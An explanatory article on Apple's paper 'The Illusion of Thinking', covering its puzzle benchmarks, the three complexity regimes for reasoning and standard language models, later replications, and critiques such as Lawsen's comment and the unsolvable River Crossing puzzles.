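# "The Illusion of Thinking": three complexity regimes for reasoning and standard language models

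## The paper, the puzzles and the models compared

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is a paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple on how well large language models solve puzzles as the puzzles get larger. A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some, called reasoning models, write out their working at length before they answer, while standard models answer without it. The Apple team gave both kinds the same four puzzles and gradually made each puzzle larger to see where the working helps.

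"The Illusion of Thinking" reports three regimes, or ranges of puzzle size, in which the two kinds of model compare differently. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it. The reasoning models could solve somewhat larger puzzles before this happened, but the paper concludes that they eventually ran into the same basic limits.

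*The Illusion of Thinking* appeared as a preprint in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues then published it at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, with an added appendix that answers the main criticisms, and posted a revised preprint in November 2025. Shojaee, who did the work during an internship at Apple, and Mirzadeh are joint first authors. Mirzadeh had also led a related earlier study. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) found that language models lost accuracy on school mathematics problems when only the numbers changed.

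### Reasoning models and standard models

Standard and reasoning models both start as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. To make a standard model, the developer then trains the base model on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. A reasoning model goes through a further stage of reinforcement learning. It attempts many problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

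The Chinese company DeepSeek has described this process for its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. It first trained a trial version by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model, without any worked examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards in that trial came from fixed rules based on whether the final answer matched or the code ran, and whether the output had the right format. The trial version reasoned well, but its working was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, therefore began with thousands of examples of readable working, then applied reinforcement learning. They then sampled the model's own outputs, kept the better ones, added material unrelated to reasoning, and trained on the result. A last round of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness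 as well as reasoning.

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, and the tokens in that trace are called thinking tokens. Shojaee and colleagues measure reasoning effort by the number of thinking tokens.

Most of the comparison rests on two pairs of models. The first is DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the same company. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) dates V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025, and gives both the same size, 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The second is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "extended thinking" on and off. According to Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), turning it on makes the same model write more before it answers, up to a budget that a developer can set.

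Shojaee and colleagues treat both as matched pairs with a common backbone, which is fair, but the pairs isolate different things. The Claude pair is a single network with the same training on both sides, so only the written reasoning differs. The two DeepSeek models share a base but were then trained differently, so a gap between them could come from the written reasoning, the training, or both. V3 had some reasoning practice too. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical study that tested both models, reports that V3's training included about 1.5 million examples of reasoning and conversation. A result that appears in both pairs is therefore stronger evidence than a result in only one.

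"The Illusion of Thinking" uses these models because their reasoning traces can be read. OpenAI did not give access to the traces of its reasoning models, so its o3-mini, at medium and high settings, appears only where final answers and token counts are enough. Some tests also include a smaller model derived from R1, and the conference version adds a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. When Anthropic released its visible reasoning feature, it warned that the text may not faithfully represent how the model arrives at its answer. A trace shows which solutions a model wrote down and in what order, but any claim about the process behind them requires further inference.

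These models date from late 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones have replaced them, so the scores describe that earlier generation.

### The four puzzles

Each puzzle has a size, N, and increasing N makes the puzzle harder. "The Illusion of Thinking" also tracks compositional depth, the number of moves a solution needs. This number grows with N at very different rates across the four puzzles.

| Puzzle | What N counts | Moves in the shortest solution | Examples |
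|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 | 7 for 3 disks, 255 for 8, 1,023 for 10 |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 | 3 for 1, 15 for 3, 120 for 10 |
| River Crossing | actor-agent pairs | roughly linear in N | 5 for 2 pairs, 11 for 3 |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly linear in N | 7 for 4 blocks |

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, ordered by size with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, taking one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the solver must first move all the others to the middle peg, then move them back on top of it afterward. A tower of N disks therefore takes twice as many moves as a tower of N − 1, plus one, for a minimum of 2^N − 1 moves.

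The models had to answer with a list of moves in which three numbers stand for each move: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Disk 1 is the smallest, and the pegs are numbered 0, 1 and 2 from the left. Here is the three-disk solution that the authors included in their instructions to the models, with the contents of each peg written from the bottom up:

| Move | Answer format | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
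|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| First | [1, 0, 2] | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| Second | [2, 0, 1] | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | [1, 2, 1] | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| Fourth | [3, 0, 2] | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| Fifth | [1, 1, 0] | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sixth | [2, 1, 2] | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| Seventh | [1, 0, 2] | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The first three moves put the two smaller disks on the middle peg, the fourth moves the largest disk, and the last three put the smaller disks back on top of it. A solution for ten disks uses the same format but has at least 1,023 entries.

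Checker Jumping uses a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty square between them. The two colours must change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over one checker of the other colour into it, but it may never move backward. With one checker of each colour, red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again.

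The formula follows from the rules. Checkers of the same colour cannot pass one another, so every checker ends exactly N + 1 squares further on, and the 2N checkers together cover 2N(N + 1) squares. Each red checker must get past each blue one by a jump, which makes N^2 jumps of two squares each. Slides of one square each cover the remaining 2N squares, so the total is N^2 + 2N moves, which equals (N + 1)^2 − 1. Every complete solution has this length, but many sequences of moves reach a dead end because checkers cannot move backward.

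In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat, which cannot travel empty. On the banks and in the boat, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones. Two pairs can cross in five trips: the second pair goes over, its agent rows back, both agents cross, the first agent rows back, and the first pair crosses. Some of the larger puzzles in the study have no solution, a fault that Alex Lawsen raised in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

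In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks by moving one block at a time from the top of a stack. In the paper, the blocks always start in two stacks, in alphabetical order, with room for a third, and must end in a single stack that interleaves the two. With four blocks, the stacks A, B and C, D (from the bottom up) must become D, B, C, A. The quickest solution is to put B on D temporarily, move A to the free space and put B on top of it, then move D, B, C and A to their final places in that order. Moving B straight to the free space and putting A on top of it takes extra moves, because it buries B, which the final stack needs early.

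### Scoring and sampling

"The Illusion of Thinking" checks answers to each puzzle with a simulator, a small program that plays through the model's list of moves from the starting position. In Tower of Hanoi, it checks that the pegs exist, that the source peg holds a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that no larger disk lands on a smaller one. After the last move, it compares the position with the goal. An answer counts as correct only if every move is legal and the goal is reached, so a ten-disk answer that goes wrong at move 900 scores the same as one that goes wrong at move 2. The paper records the position of the first wrong move separately.

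A solution that reaches the goal counts as correct even if it is not the shortest. The main text describes the aim of Blocks World as finding the minimum number of moves, but neither the instructions to the models nor the simulator enforces this.

"The Illusion of Thinking" analyses 25 answers per model at each puzzle size N. Since N fixes the starting position and the goal, these are repeated attempts at the same puzzle. They differ because the paper uses a temperature of 1.0. At each step, a language model computes a score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At 1.0, the program draws the next token from the model's unaltered probabilities. Near zero, it would almost always pick the most probable token, and the 25 attempts would be nearly identical.

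Twenty-five attempts are enough to show a large change in accuracy but too few to measure a small one, since each answer changes the result by four percentage points. If a model's true success rate is 50%, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of ten points, so a modest gap between two models at a single puzzle size means little unless neighbouring sizes show it too. Even a measured rate of zero is inexact, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would still fail all 25 attempts about 7% of the time.

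Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens. "The Illusion of Thinking" leaves answers that did not follow the requested format, such as unreadable lists, out of its accuracy figures, so the number of answers behind each figure probably varies somewhat. One reported accuracy, 18.2%, cannot come from exactly 25 answers.

The instructions gave the rules, an example and the answer format. They also told the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a possible solution in their reasoning. The researchers could then extract these candidate solutions from the reasoning traces and check them with the same simulators they used for the final answers.

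### Why puzzles

The study grew out of uneven results on mathematics benchmarks. The gap between reasoning and standard models varied from one test to the next, and the researchers could not tell whether newer tests were harder or fewer of their questions had appeared in the training data. Puzzles were meant to separate these two explanations. The experimenter can raise the difficulty in small steps while keeping the rules fixed, the instructions contain all the knowledge needed to solve them, and a simulator can check intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

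Shojaee and colleagues also argue that puzzles avoid the contamination common in established benchmarks, where test questions and their answers appear in the training data. This is the weakest of their reasons for using puzzles. Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, and a Claude 3.7 Sonnet trace reprinted in the paper contains a description of it as a classic problem and the formula for the solution's length, both before the first move. Training data is less likely to include the full list of moves for a large tower than the method for producing it, so the argument has some force at large N and very little at small N. The paper also suggests that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which may be why models do badly on them. If so, exposure in training still affects the results, and affects some puzzles more than others. For this reason, the paper mostly follows each model within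 one puzzle as N rises and is wary of ranking the puzzles against one another.

"The Illusion of Thinking" acknowledges other limits. Its four puzzles cover a narrow range of reasoning and leave out problems that depend on knowledge of the world. The researchers had access to the closed models only through the companies' interfaces, so they could not examine what happened inside the networks. The method also requires tasks in which a program can check whether each step is correct, which may not be possible in less structured fields.

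## Comparison at equal compute on easy and medium puzzles

A reasoning model usually writes far more text per attempt than a standard model, so comparing single attempts gives it more computation. Shojaee and colleagues therefore also compare the two kinds of model at equal token budgets, where each model makes as many attempts as the budget allows. They score each model by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

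Here is an invented example with a budget of 40,000 tokens:

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Success per attempt | Attempts | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10,000 | 50% | 4 | 1 − 0.5^4 = 94% |
| Standard | 2,000 | 15% | 20 | 1 − 0.85^20 = 96% |

The reasoning model is more than three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the standard model is slightly ahead when both use the same number of tokens.

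Pass@k assumes that something can identify the correct attempt, as the simulator can for the puzzles. A person with twenty answers to a new mathematics problem would have to choose one, perhaps the most common, and with a 15% success rate that answer may well be wrong. Pass@k is therefore an upper bound on what a user would get from repeated attempts.

The example also assumes the same success rate on every problem. Suppose instead that the standard model solved half the problems 30% of the time and never solved the other half. Its average success rate would still be 15%, but its pass@20 would be only about 50%, because extra attempts don't help with problems it never solves.

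### The mathematics results

Before testing the models on puzzles, the Apple team ran this comparison on three sets of mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. The other two sets come from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest for school students that has 30 problems a year.

On MATH-500, the reasoning and standard models had similar pass@k at equal budgets, consistent with earlier work by Yang Yue and colleagues and by Wenjie Ma and colleagues, which Shojaee and colleagues cite. The reasoning models had higher pass@k on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025. The conference version describes the change from MATH-500 to AIME 2024 as slight.

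Shojaee and colleagues considered three possible reasons why reasoning models do better on such tests: more exposure to benchmark problems in training, more tokens used on each answer, and abilities gained through reinforcement learning. Equal token budgets control for the second but don't separate the other two. Perhaps the newer tests are harder, and long reasoning helps most on hard problems. Or perhaps the older tests are contaminated and both kinds of model can recall solutions, which would hide a difference that shows up on new problems.

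There is some evidence for contamination. Human contestants scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier, yet the models scored lower on them. The dates are also consistent with contamination, since the first 2025 exam took place on February 6, after the original releases of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. But the human averages come from different groups of students, 30 problems are a small sample, and problems that are easier for students may not be easier for models. Because of this uncertainty, "The Illusion of Thinking" turns to puzzles.

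### Two graphs behind the three regimes

The evidence for the three regimes comes from two graphs. One plots pass@k against the token budget at low, medium and high complexity, averaged over all four puzzles. The other plots accuracy for each puzzle at each size, without matching token budgets. The abstract presents all three regimes as results at equal compute, but only the pass@k graph compares the models at equal compute.

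The medium and hard regimes appear in both graphs. The strong version of the easy regime, in which standard models outperform reasoning models, appears in the caption of the pass@k graph. This is weak evidence that reasoning does harm, because matching tokens gives more attempts to the model with shorter answers. Suppose both models solve an easy puzzle 90% of the time, the standard model in 500 tokens and the reasoning model in 5,000. With 5,000 tokens each, the reasoning model gets one attempt and scores 90%, while the standard model gets ten and scores almost 100%, even though reasoning did not make any answer less accurate. Testing whether reasoning makes answers worse requires comparing single attempts.

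Averaging over the puzzles also hides differences between them. If standard models led by 20 points on one easy puzzle and tied on the other three, the graph would show a five-point lead on easy puzzles. The number of moves does not show which puzzles are easy for a model either. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The accuracy graph avoids the averaging problem by plotting each puzzle separately, but it does not show how much compute each answer used.

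### Easy puzzles

In their abstract, Shojaee and colleagues write that standard models "surprisingly outperform" reasoning models in the easy regime, but their results section describes the performance of standard models as "comparable to, or even better than" that of reasoning models, with fewer tokens. The second wording is safer because, with so few answers at each puzzle size, a small lead in accuracy could easily be chance, whereas the difference in token use is large.

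"The Illusion of Thinking" looks for an explanation in the reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recording where each candidate solution appeared in the trace and whether it was correct. On easy puzzles, Claude often wrote down a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. In Tower of Hanoi with one to four disks, the share of candidates that were correct fell or fluctuated as the trace went on. Researchers call this continued work after finding the answer "overthinking."

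"The Illusion of Thinking" exaggerates the decline by counting only the first copy of any list of moves that appears more than once in a trace. Tower of Hanoi has a single shortest solution, so once Claude has written it down, every later candidate that counts must be either a longer correct solution or a wrong one. If Claude gives the right answer, confirms it five times and then tries one faulty variation, the data contain only one early success and one late failure. The graph therefore shows that Claude wrote down wrong alternatives after right answers, but it leaves out the times Claude rechecked a right answer and confirmed it.

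An example in the appendix consists entirely of such confirmations. Given a tower of two disks, Claude immediately finds the correct solution, which is to move the small disk to the middle peg, the large disk to the third peg, and the small disk onto the large one. The trace then repeats these three moves six more times, and Claude writes "I'm overthinking this" just before the last repeat. The first repeat is an ordinary check. Two others concern the goal description, which was garbled in the prompt and seemed to leave out the larger disk. Another follows a remark about finding the minimum number of moves, a request that does not appear in the instructions printed in the paper.

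The final answer is correct, so the repetition used extra tokens but didn't reduce accuracy. Some of it was a reasonable response to a faulty prompt. The example fairly illustrates overthinking, but it doesn't support the claim that standard models are more accurate on easy puzzles.

### Medium puzzles

On medium puzzles, the reasoning models lead in both graphs. Matching the tokens strengthens the evidence, because the standard model gets more attempts and still does worse. Repeated attempts can make up for a success rate of 15%, as in the first example, but they help little when the rate is very low. If a standard model solved a puzzle once in a thousand attempts, twenty attempts would give it only about a 2% chance of success.

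Shojaee and colleagues report this pattern for both main pairs of models. The Claude pair matters most because its two versions share the same training. An appendix to the conference version gives results for a third pair, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. These models have about 32 billion parameters each, far fewer than the DeepSeek models, so they extend the comparison to a smaller scale. Like the DeepSeek pair, however, they differ in training as well as in written reasoning.

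The traces change on medium puzzles too. Claude's early candidate solutions are mostly wrong, and the correct ones tend to come late. In Tower of Hanoi with five to seven disks, which takes between 31 and 127 moves, the share of correct candidates rises slightly as the trace goes on. This could be because the model uses its failed attempts. But if the model tried one solution after another and stopped at one that seemed right, the correct solution would also come last, whether or not the earlier failures had helped. The positions of the solutions don't show which explanation is right.

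### Later tests of the easy regime

Later studies have found that reasoning often wastes tokens on easy problems, but only some have found that it lowers accuracy. The most direct tests use hybrid models, which can answer with thinking on or off. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several of these models on simple questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. A standard model, Llama-4-Maverick, wrote 1,327 of the questions across 72 subjects. The researchers kept a question only if the same model then gave the expected answer in all eight attempts. They added 133 problems from the two easiest levels of a mathematics benchmark.

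They also built a harder set, with 11 kinds of reasoning task and two mathematics contests. It includes only tasks on which a small model with thinking on beat a much larger one with thinking off by more than ten percentage points.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to generate new problems, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the exact problem before. Its easy tasks include arithmetic, counting and simple statistics, and in its medium tasks, models continue number sequences. In most of its pairs, the two models were trained separately. The table gives accuracy in both studies, in percent.

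| Study | Model or pair | Easy, standard | Easy, reasoning | Harder, standard | Harder, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 | 93.8 | 6.9 | 29.2 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 95.9 | 98.1 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 96.9 | 98.3 | 18.9 | 55.5 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 | 99.3 | 32.1 | 58.3 |
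| Srivastava and colleagues | Phi-4-mini and its reasoning version | 54.8 | 70.2 | 24.6 | 53.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Phi-4 and its reasoning version | 78.9 | 72.2 | 38.2 | 61.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, instruct and thinking versions | 91.9 | 90.5 | 73.5 | 75.6 |

Thinking raised the accuracy of all four hybrid models on the easy questions, by between 1.4 and 4.8 points. For these small gains, Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 706 thinking tokens per question, and the three Qwen models used more than 1,500. Aggarwal and colleagues describe this as overthinking without improved performance, which is slightly harsher than their results justify. Accuracy rose even though their filter favoured standard models, since a standard model reliably got most of the questions right.

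The results in *BeyondBench* are mixed. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, closely fits the pattern in "The Illusion of Thinking". The standard version did better on easy tasks, using an average of 379 tokens to the reasoning version's 6,066, while the reasoning version did better on medium tasks. Formatting errors explain little of the gap on easy tasks, because both versions followed the required format at least 96% of the time. But the reasoning version of the smaller Phi-4-mini scored 15 points higher than the standard version on easy tasks, and the two versions of Qwen3-30B scored about the same. The extra training that produced each reasoning version may matter as much as the length of its answers.

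The advantage on harder problems is more consistent, with the reasoning model ahead in every row. The large gaps Aggarwal and colleagues found partly result from how they chose the tasks, and neither study matched token use in these comparisons. On the harder set, Claude Sonnet 4 used about six times as many tokens with thinking on as with it off.

Thinking can still make more recent models less accurate. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests simple operations on text characters. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with thinking off when the prompt included one solved example, and did worse with thinking on. The harm was clearest when the model had to decide whether a string was a palindrome. For Google's Gemma4-31B, the setting made almost no difference on such tasks. The study attributes the harm to variation in the form of the output on tasks that the model already solves nearly every time. If that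 is right, a model can understand an easy problem and still get it wrong after long reasoning.

Other experiments remove some or all of the working from reasoning models. *DyCon* (2026) reports that skipping the thinking stage had much less effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on harder benchmarks, where accuracy fell. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a narrower intervention, which made a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 less likely to produce words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". This shortened each answer by about 1,000 tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged at all five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Such second-guessing may therefore be wasteful on hard problems as well as easy ones, even where the rest of the working is necessary. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found that 30%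 to 60% of the thinking steps in leading open-source reasoning models had minimal causal impact on the answers to mathematics questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), however, found that on theory-of-mind tests, which ask what the characters in a story know or believe, long reasoning lowered accuracy only when the tasks were highly complex. On two of the less complex benchmarks, raising the reasoning effort made no significant difference to accuracy.

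## Collapse on hard puzzles, and faults in the tests

Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models, counting o3-mini's two settings separately, on puzzles of increasing size N. Every model's accuracy fell as N rose and eventually reached zero, at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle.

| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | about 8 disks (9 for DeepSeek-R1) | 255 (511) |
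| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks | at least 30, since every block has to move |

The text of "The Illusion of Thinking" gives no exact puzzle size for the collapse on Checker Jumping, but it reports consistent failure on puzzles that need on the order of ten moves. A puzzle with three checkers of each colour needs 15 moves.

In Tower of Hanoi, models solved more than half of the puzzles with about seven disks, which take roughly 100 moves, but almost none with one or two more disks. The drop is steep partly because difficulty is counted in disks, and each added disk doubles the length of the solution.

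Reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero at larger puzzle sizes than that of their standard counterparts. On average, they also got further into a solution before their first wrong move, but the position of that move varied more from one answer to the next. On the largest puzzles, where both kinds of model failed, the standard model sometimes got further than the reasoning model.

The Apple team also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness. R1 still collapsed, at somewhat smaller puzzle sizes. It failed at eight disks in Tower of Hanoi and four blocks in Blocks World, where it had succeeded 18.2% and 44.1% of the time with sampling. But without randomness, each size yields little more than one answer, and a model that succeeds 18% of the time will usually fail a single attempt. The test therefore shows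 that the collapse does not depend on sampling, but only roughly where it begins.

### The fall in thinking tokens

Thinking tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then fell as accuracy approached zero. The fall was largest in the two o3-mini versions and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the models were well below their output limits when their token use fell, so Shojaee and colleagues infer a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

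The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The models left tokens unused, but nobody made them continue, so the experiment cannot show whether more thinking would have helped. The size of the fall also differed between models, which suggests that training influences it.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued in remarks quoted by the technology news site The Decoder that the models had recognised their limits and looked for alternatives to carrying out thousands of error-prone steps one by one. This is plausible for Tower of Hanoi, the only one of the four puzzles with solutions that long. But Shojaee and colleagues report the same rise and fall in most of their combinations of model and puzzle, so solution length can be only part of the explanation.

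### Alex Lawsen's comment

In the best-known reply to the Apple paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (June 10, 2025), Opus and Lawsen argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, which wrote much of the text. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", a response to the paper, mainly objected that long Tower of Hanoi solutions did not fit within the models' output limits and that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. It added that an automatic scorer cannot tell whether a model cannot solve a puzzle or chooses not to write out every move. As evidence, it cited a Twitter user's rerun of the Tower of Hanoi test, in which a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

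They also asked for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, rather than a list of moves. They report "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in under 5,000 tokens. They don't say how many trials they ran, and they admit in a footnote that there were too few for a strong statistical result.

The test does show that these models could produce the method for solving the puzzle. But it provides little evidence about the collapse, because the program for 15 disks is the same as the program for three, with one number changed. Asking for a program therefore removes the differences in complexity that the Apple team was testing.

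The comment spread widely as a serious rebuttal, but Lawsen explained in a post called "When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral" that it was a joke and contained errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a passage in which Lawsen recalls realising "I'd messed up" when a researcher said that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. This meant that what Lawsen had intended as "obvious satire" was hard to tell from serious submissions.

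Critics of language models made use of the admission. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and concluded that the Apple paper still looked basically correct. Kellogg also described the comment as a joke, but thought it identified real problems. The objections about output length and River Crossing can both be checked directly, with very different results.

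### Did the answers run out of room?

The first version of the comment got the arithmetic wrong. Opus and Lawsen assumed that the models had to write out the full sequence of moves at every step, so the token count would grow with the square of the number of moves, as 5(2^N − 1)^2 plus a constant for N disks. Eight disks would then take about 325,000 tokens, five times the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek-R1.

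The instructions asked only for one complete list in the answer and one for each candidate solution in the reasoning. The formula also conflicts with the results, since R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in some attempts. The calculation based on the formula is wrong too, because 64,000 tokens would be enough for six disks, not the seven or eight stated in the comment.

Lawsen's revised version, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, corrects these errors and assumes about 10 tokens per move, with each move written once. This gives the following lengths for a single list:

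| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Share of the 64,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

A complete answer for 13 or more disks was therefore impossible for Claude and R1, and it was a mistake to score those sizes as failures of reasoning. Twelve disks is a doubtful case, because a model that wrote the list of moves once in its reasoning and again in its answer, as the instructions encouraged, would need about 82,000 tokens in all.

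At eight disks, though, the full list of moves would fit within the token limit about 25 times. The revised comment accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. Answer length hardly matters in the other puzzles. At the same number of tokens per move, even ten checkers of each colour would take only about 1,200 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models also go wrong too early for the limit to be responsible. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically comes at about move 40 according to their answer to critics, or about move 50 according to figures elsewhere in the same appendix. By then, the model has written only 400 or 500 tokens of its list. With ten disks, the first error typically comes at about move 100 of 1,023. If the models had run out of room, their moves would have been legal until the text broke off.

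The errors also come at inconsistent points. Models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but made more than 100 correct moves with ten. Moving 12 disks to the third peg requires first moving 11 to the middle peg, which in turn requires first moving ten to the third peg. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are therefore the whole ten-disk solution. Chance may explain some of the difference between individual answers, but the early moves are no harder with 12 disks than with ten.

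The revised paper leaves out towers of more than 12 disks. This removes the sizes whose solutions could not fit in the budget, but does not affect the collapse at eight or nine disks. Answer length could still contribute to the collapse if a model predicts that its answer will be long and works less carefully from the start. It would then make early mistakes with most of its budget unused. Ruling this out requires a test in which the model never has to write a long answer.

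### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The other main objection is correct. In River Crossing, an actor cannot be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Under this rule, six or more actor-agent pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people.

When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be on the same bank as their own agent, because otherwise they would be with somebody else's. Each bank therefore holds only complete pairs. The trip that first splits up the agents can carry at most three of them, so at most three pairs are then on the far bank. Unless all the agents go back and undo the split, a complete pair has to return with the boat, which leaves at most two. The next trip can take only one pair, because two pairs need four seats, so the number across goes back up to at most three and the cycle repeats.

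The crossing can then continue only if all the agents still on the near bank cross together, and the boat holds three. Two pairs are already across, so at most five pairs can cross. With a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross, because two pairs can go over and one can return, moving one more pair across on each round trip.

According to the main text of the original preprint, the boat held three people for all the larger puzzles. If so, a model given six pairs would have scored zero whatever it answered. Opus and Lawsen compared this to penalising a program for correctly reporting that a problem has no solution, although they gave no example of a model identifying the puzzle as impossible.

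The preprint's appendix made it less certain which boat the researchers had used. It gives the capacity as "typically" three for larger puzzles and adds "N ≤ 5" in brackets, which suggests that whoever wrote it knew about the limit. A commenter pointed this out to Lawrence Chan, who had criticised the experiment as impossible. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading and that the puzzles would have been solvable if the team had switched to a boat for four. But Chan noted that the paper never mentions such a boat, and that the person who specified the puzzles might have known about the limit while the person who ran them did not.

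Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, so the uncertainty no longer affects their results. They reply that the collapse already occurred at three pairs, where a solution exists. That answers the objection for the models they tested. The revised paper also removes the request for the "minimum" sequence of moves from the Blocks World instructions.

Some of the failures occur on small puzzles. In a trace reprinted in the appendix, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries to take two pairs across. It rejects three legal positions as violations of the rule, then fails to notice that the third trip of its final answer breaks the rule by leaving the first actor with the second agent. That answer also begins with two trips that Claude had rejected earlier. The instructions printed in the paper include a correct solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format. Neither the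 length of the answer nor the size of the boat can explain this failure.

### A replication with shorter answers and solvable puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model that the Apple team had not used. It ran each setting ten times, enough to distinguish reliable success from reliable failure but not much more.

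For Tower of Hanoi, they used three to ten disks and asked for the solution in short batches. Each request gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next request started from the resulting position. The model never had to write a long list of moves, but it still failed consistently from about eight disks. As in the Apple study, the average number of tokens per request rose with the number of disks and then fell near the point of failure, even though each request called for only a few moves.

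This is good evidence that answer length is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that shorter answers do not help. The researchers had no results for Gemini writing the full list at once, so they compared it with Claude and DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracies they estimated by eye from the Apple paper's graphs. Working in batches may also add difficulty, because a model given a position halfway through the puzzle has to work out which stage of the solution it has reached.

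In a second version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. This version did worse, and failures began at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Their token use stayed high even on puzzles they could not solve, so failure does not always come with a drop in token use.

River Crossing gave very different results. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, with two to 100 pairs and boats for two, three or four. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one return, over and over, until the last two pairs cross together, for a total of 197 trips. The result shows that the model could write a long, correct list of trips when the pattern was simple, but it is much weaker evidence of an ability to search for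 a solution.

The hardest puzzle had five pairs and a boat for three, followed by four pairs with the same boat. Five pairs is the most that such a boat can get across, and exactly two pairs have to be across when the last three agents leave together. The researchers attribute the difficulty to the small number of workable solutions, which is consistent with this constraint. But they also say that puzzles with more than five pairs and the same boat have a broader range of solutions, although by their own rule these puzzles have none.

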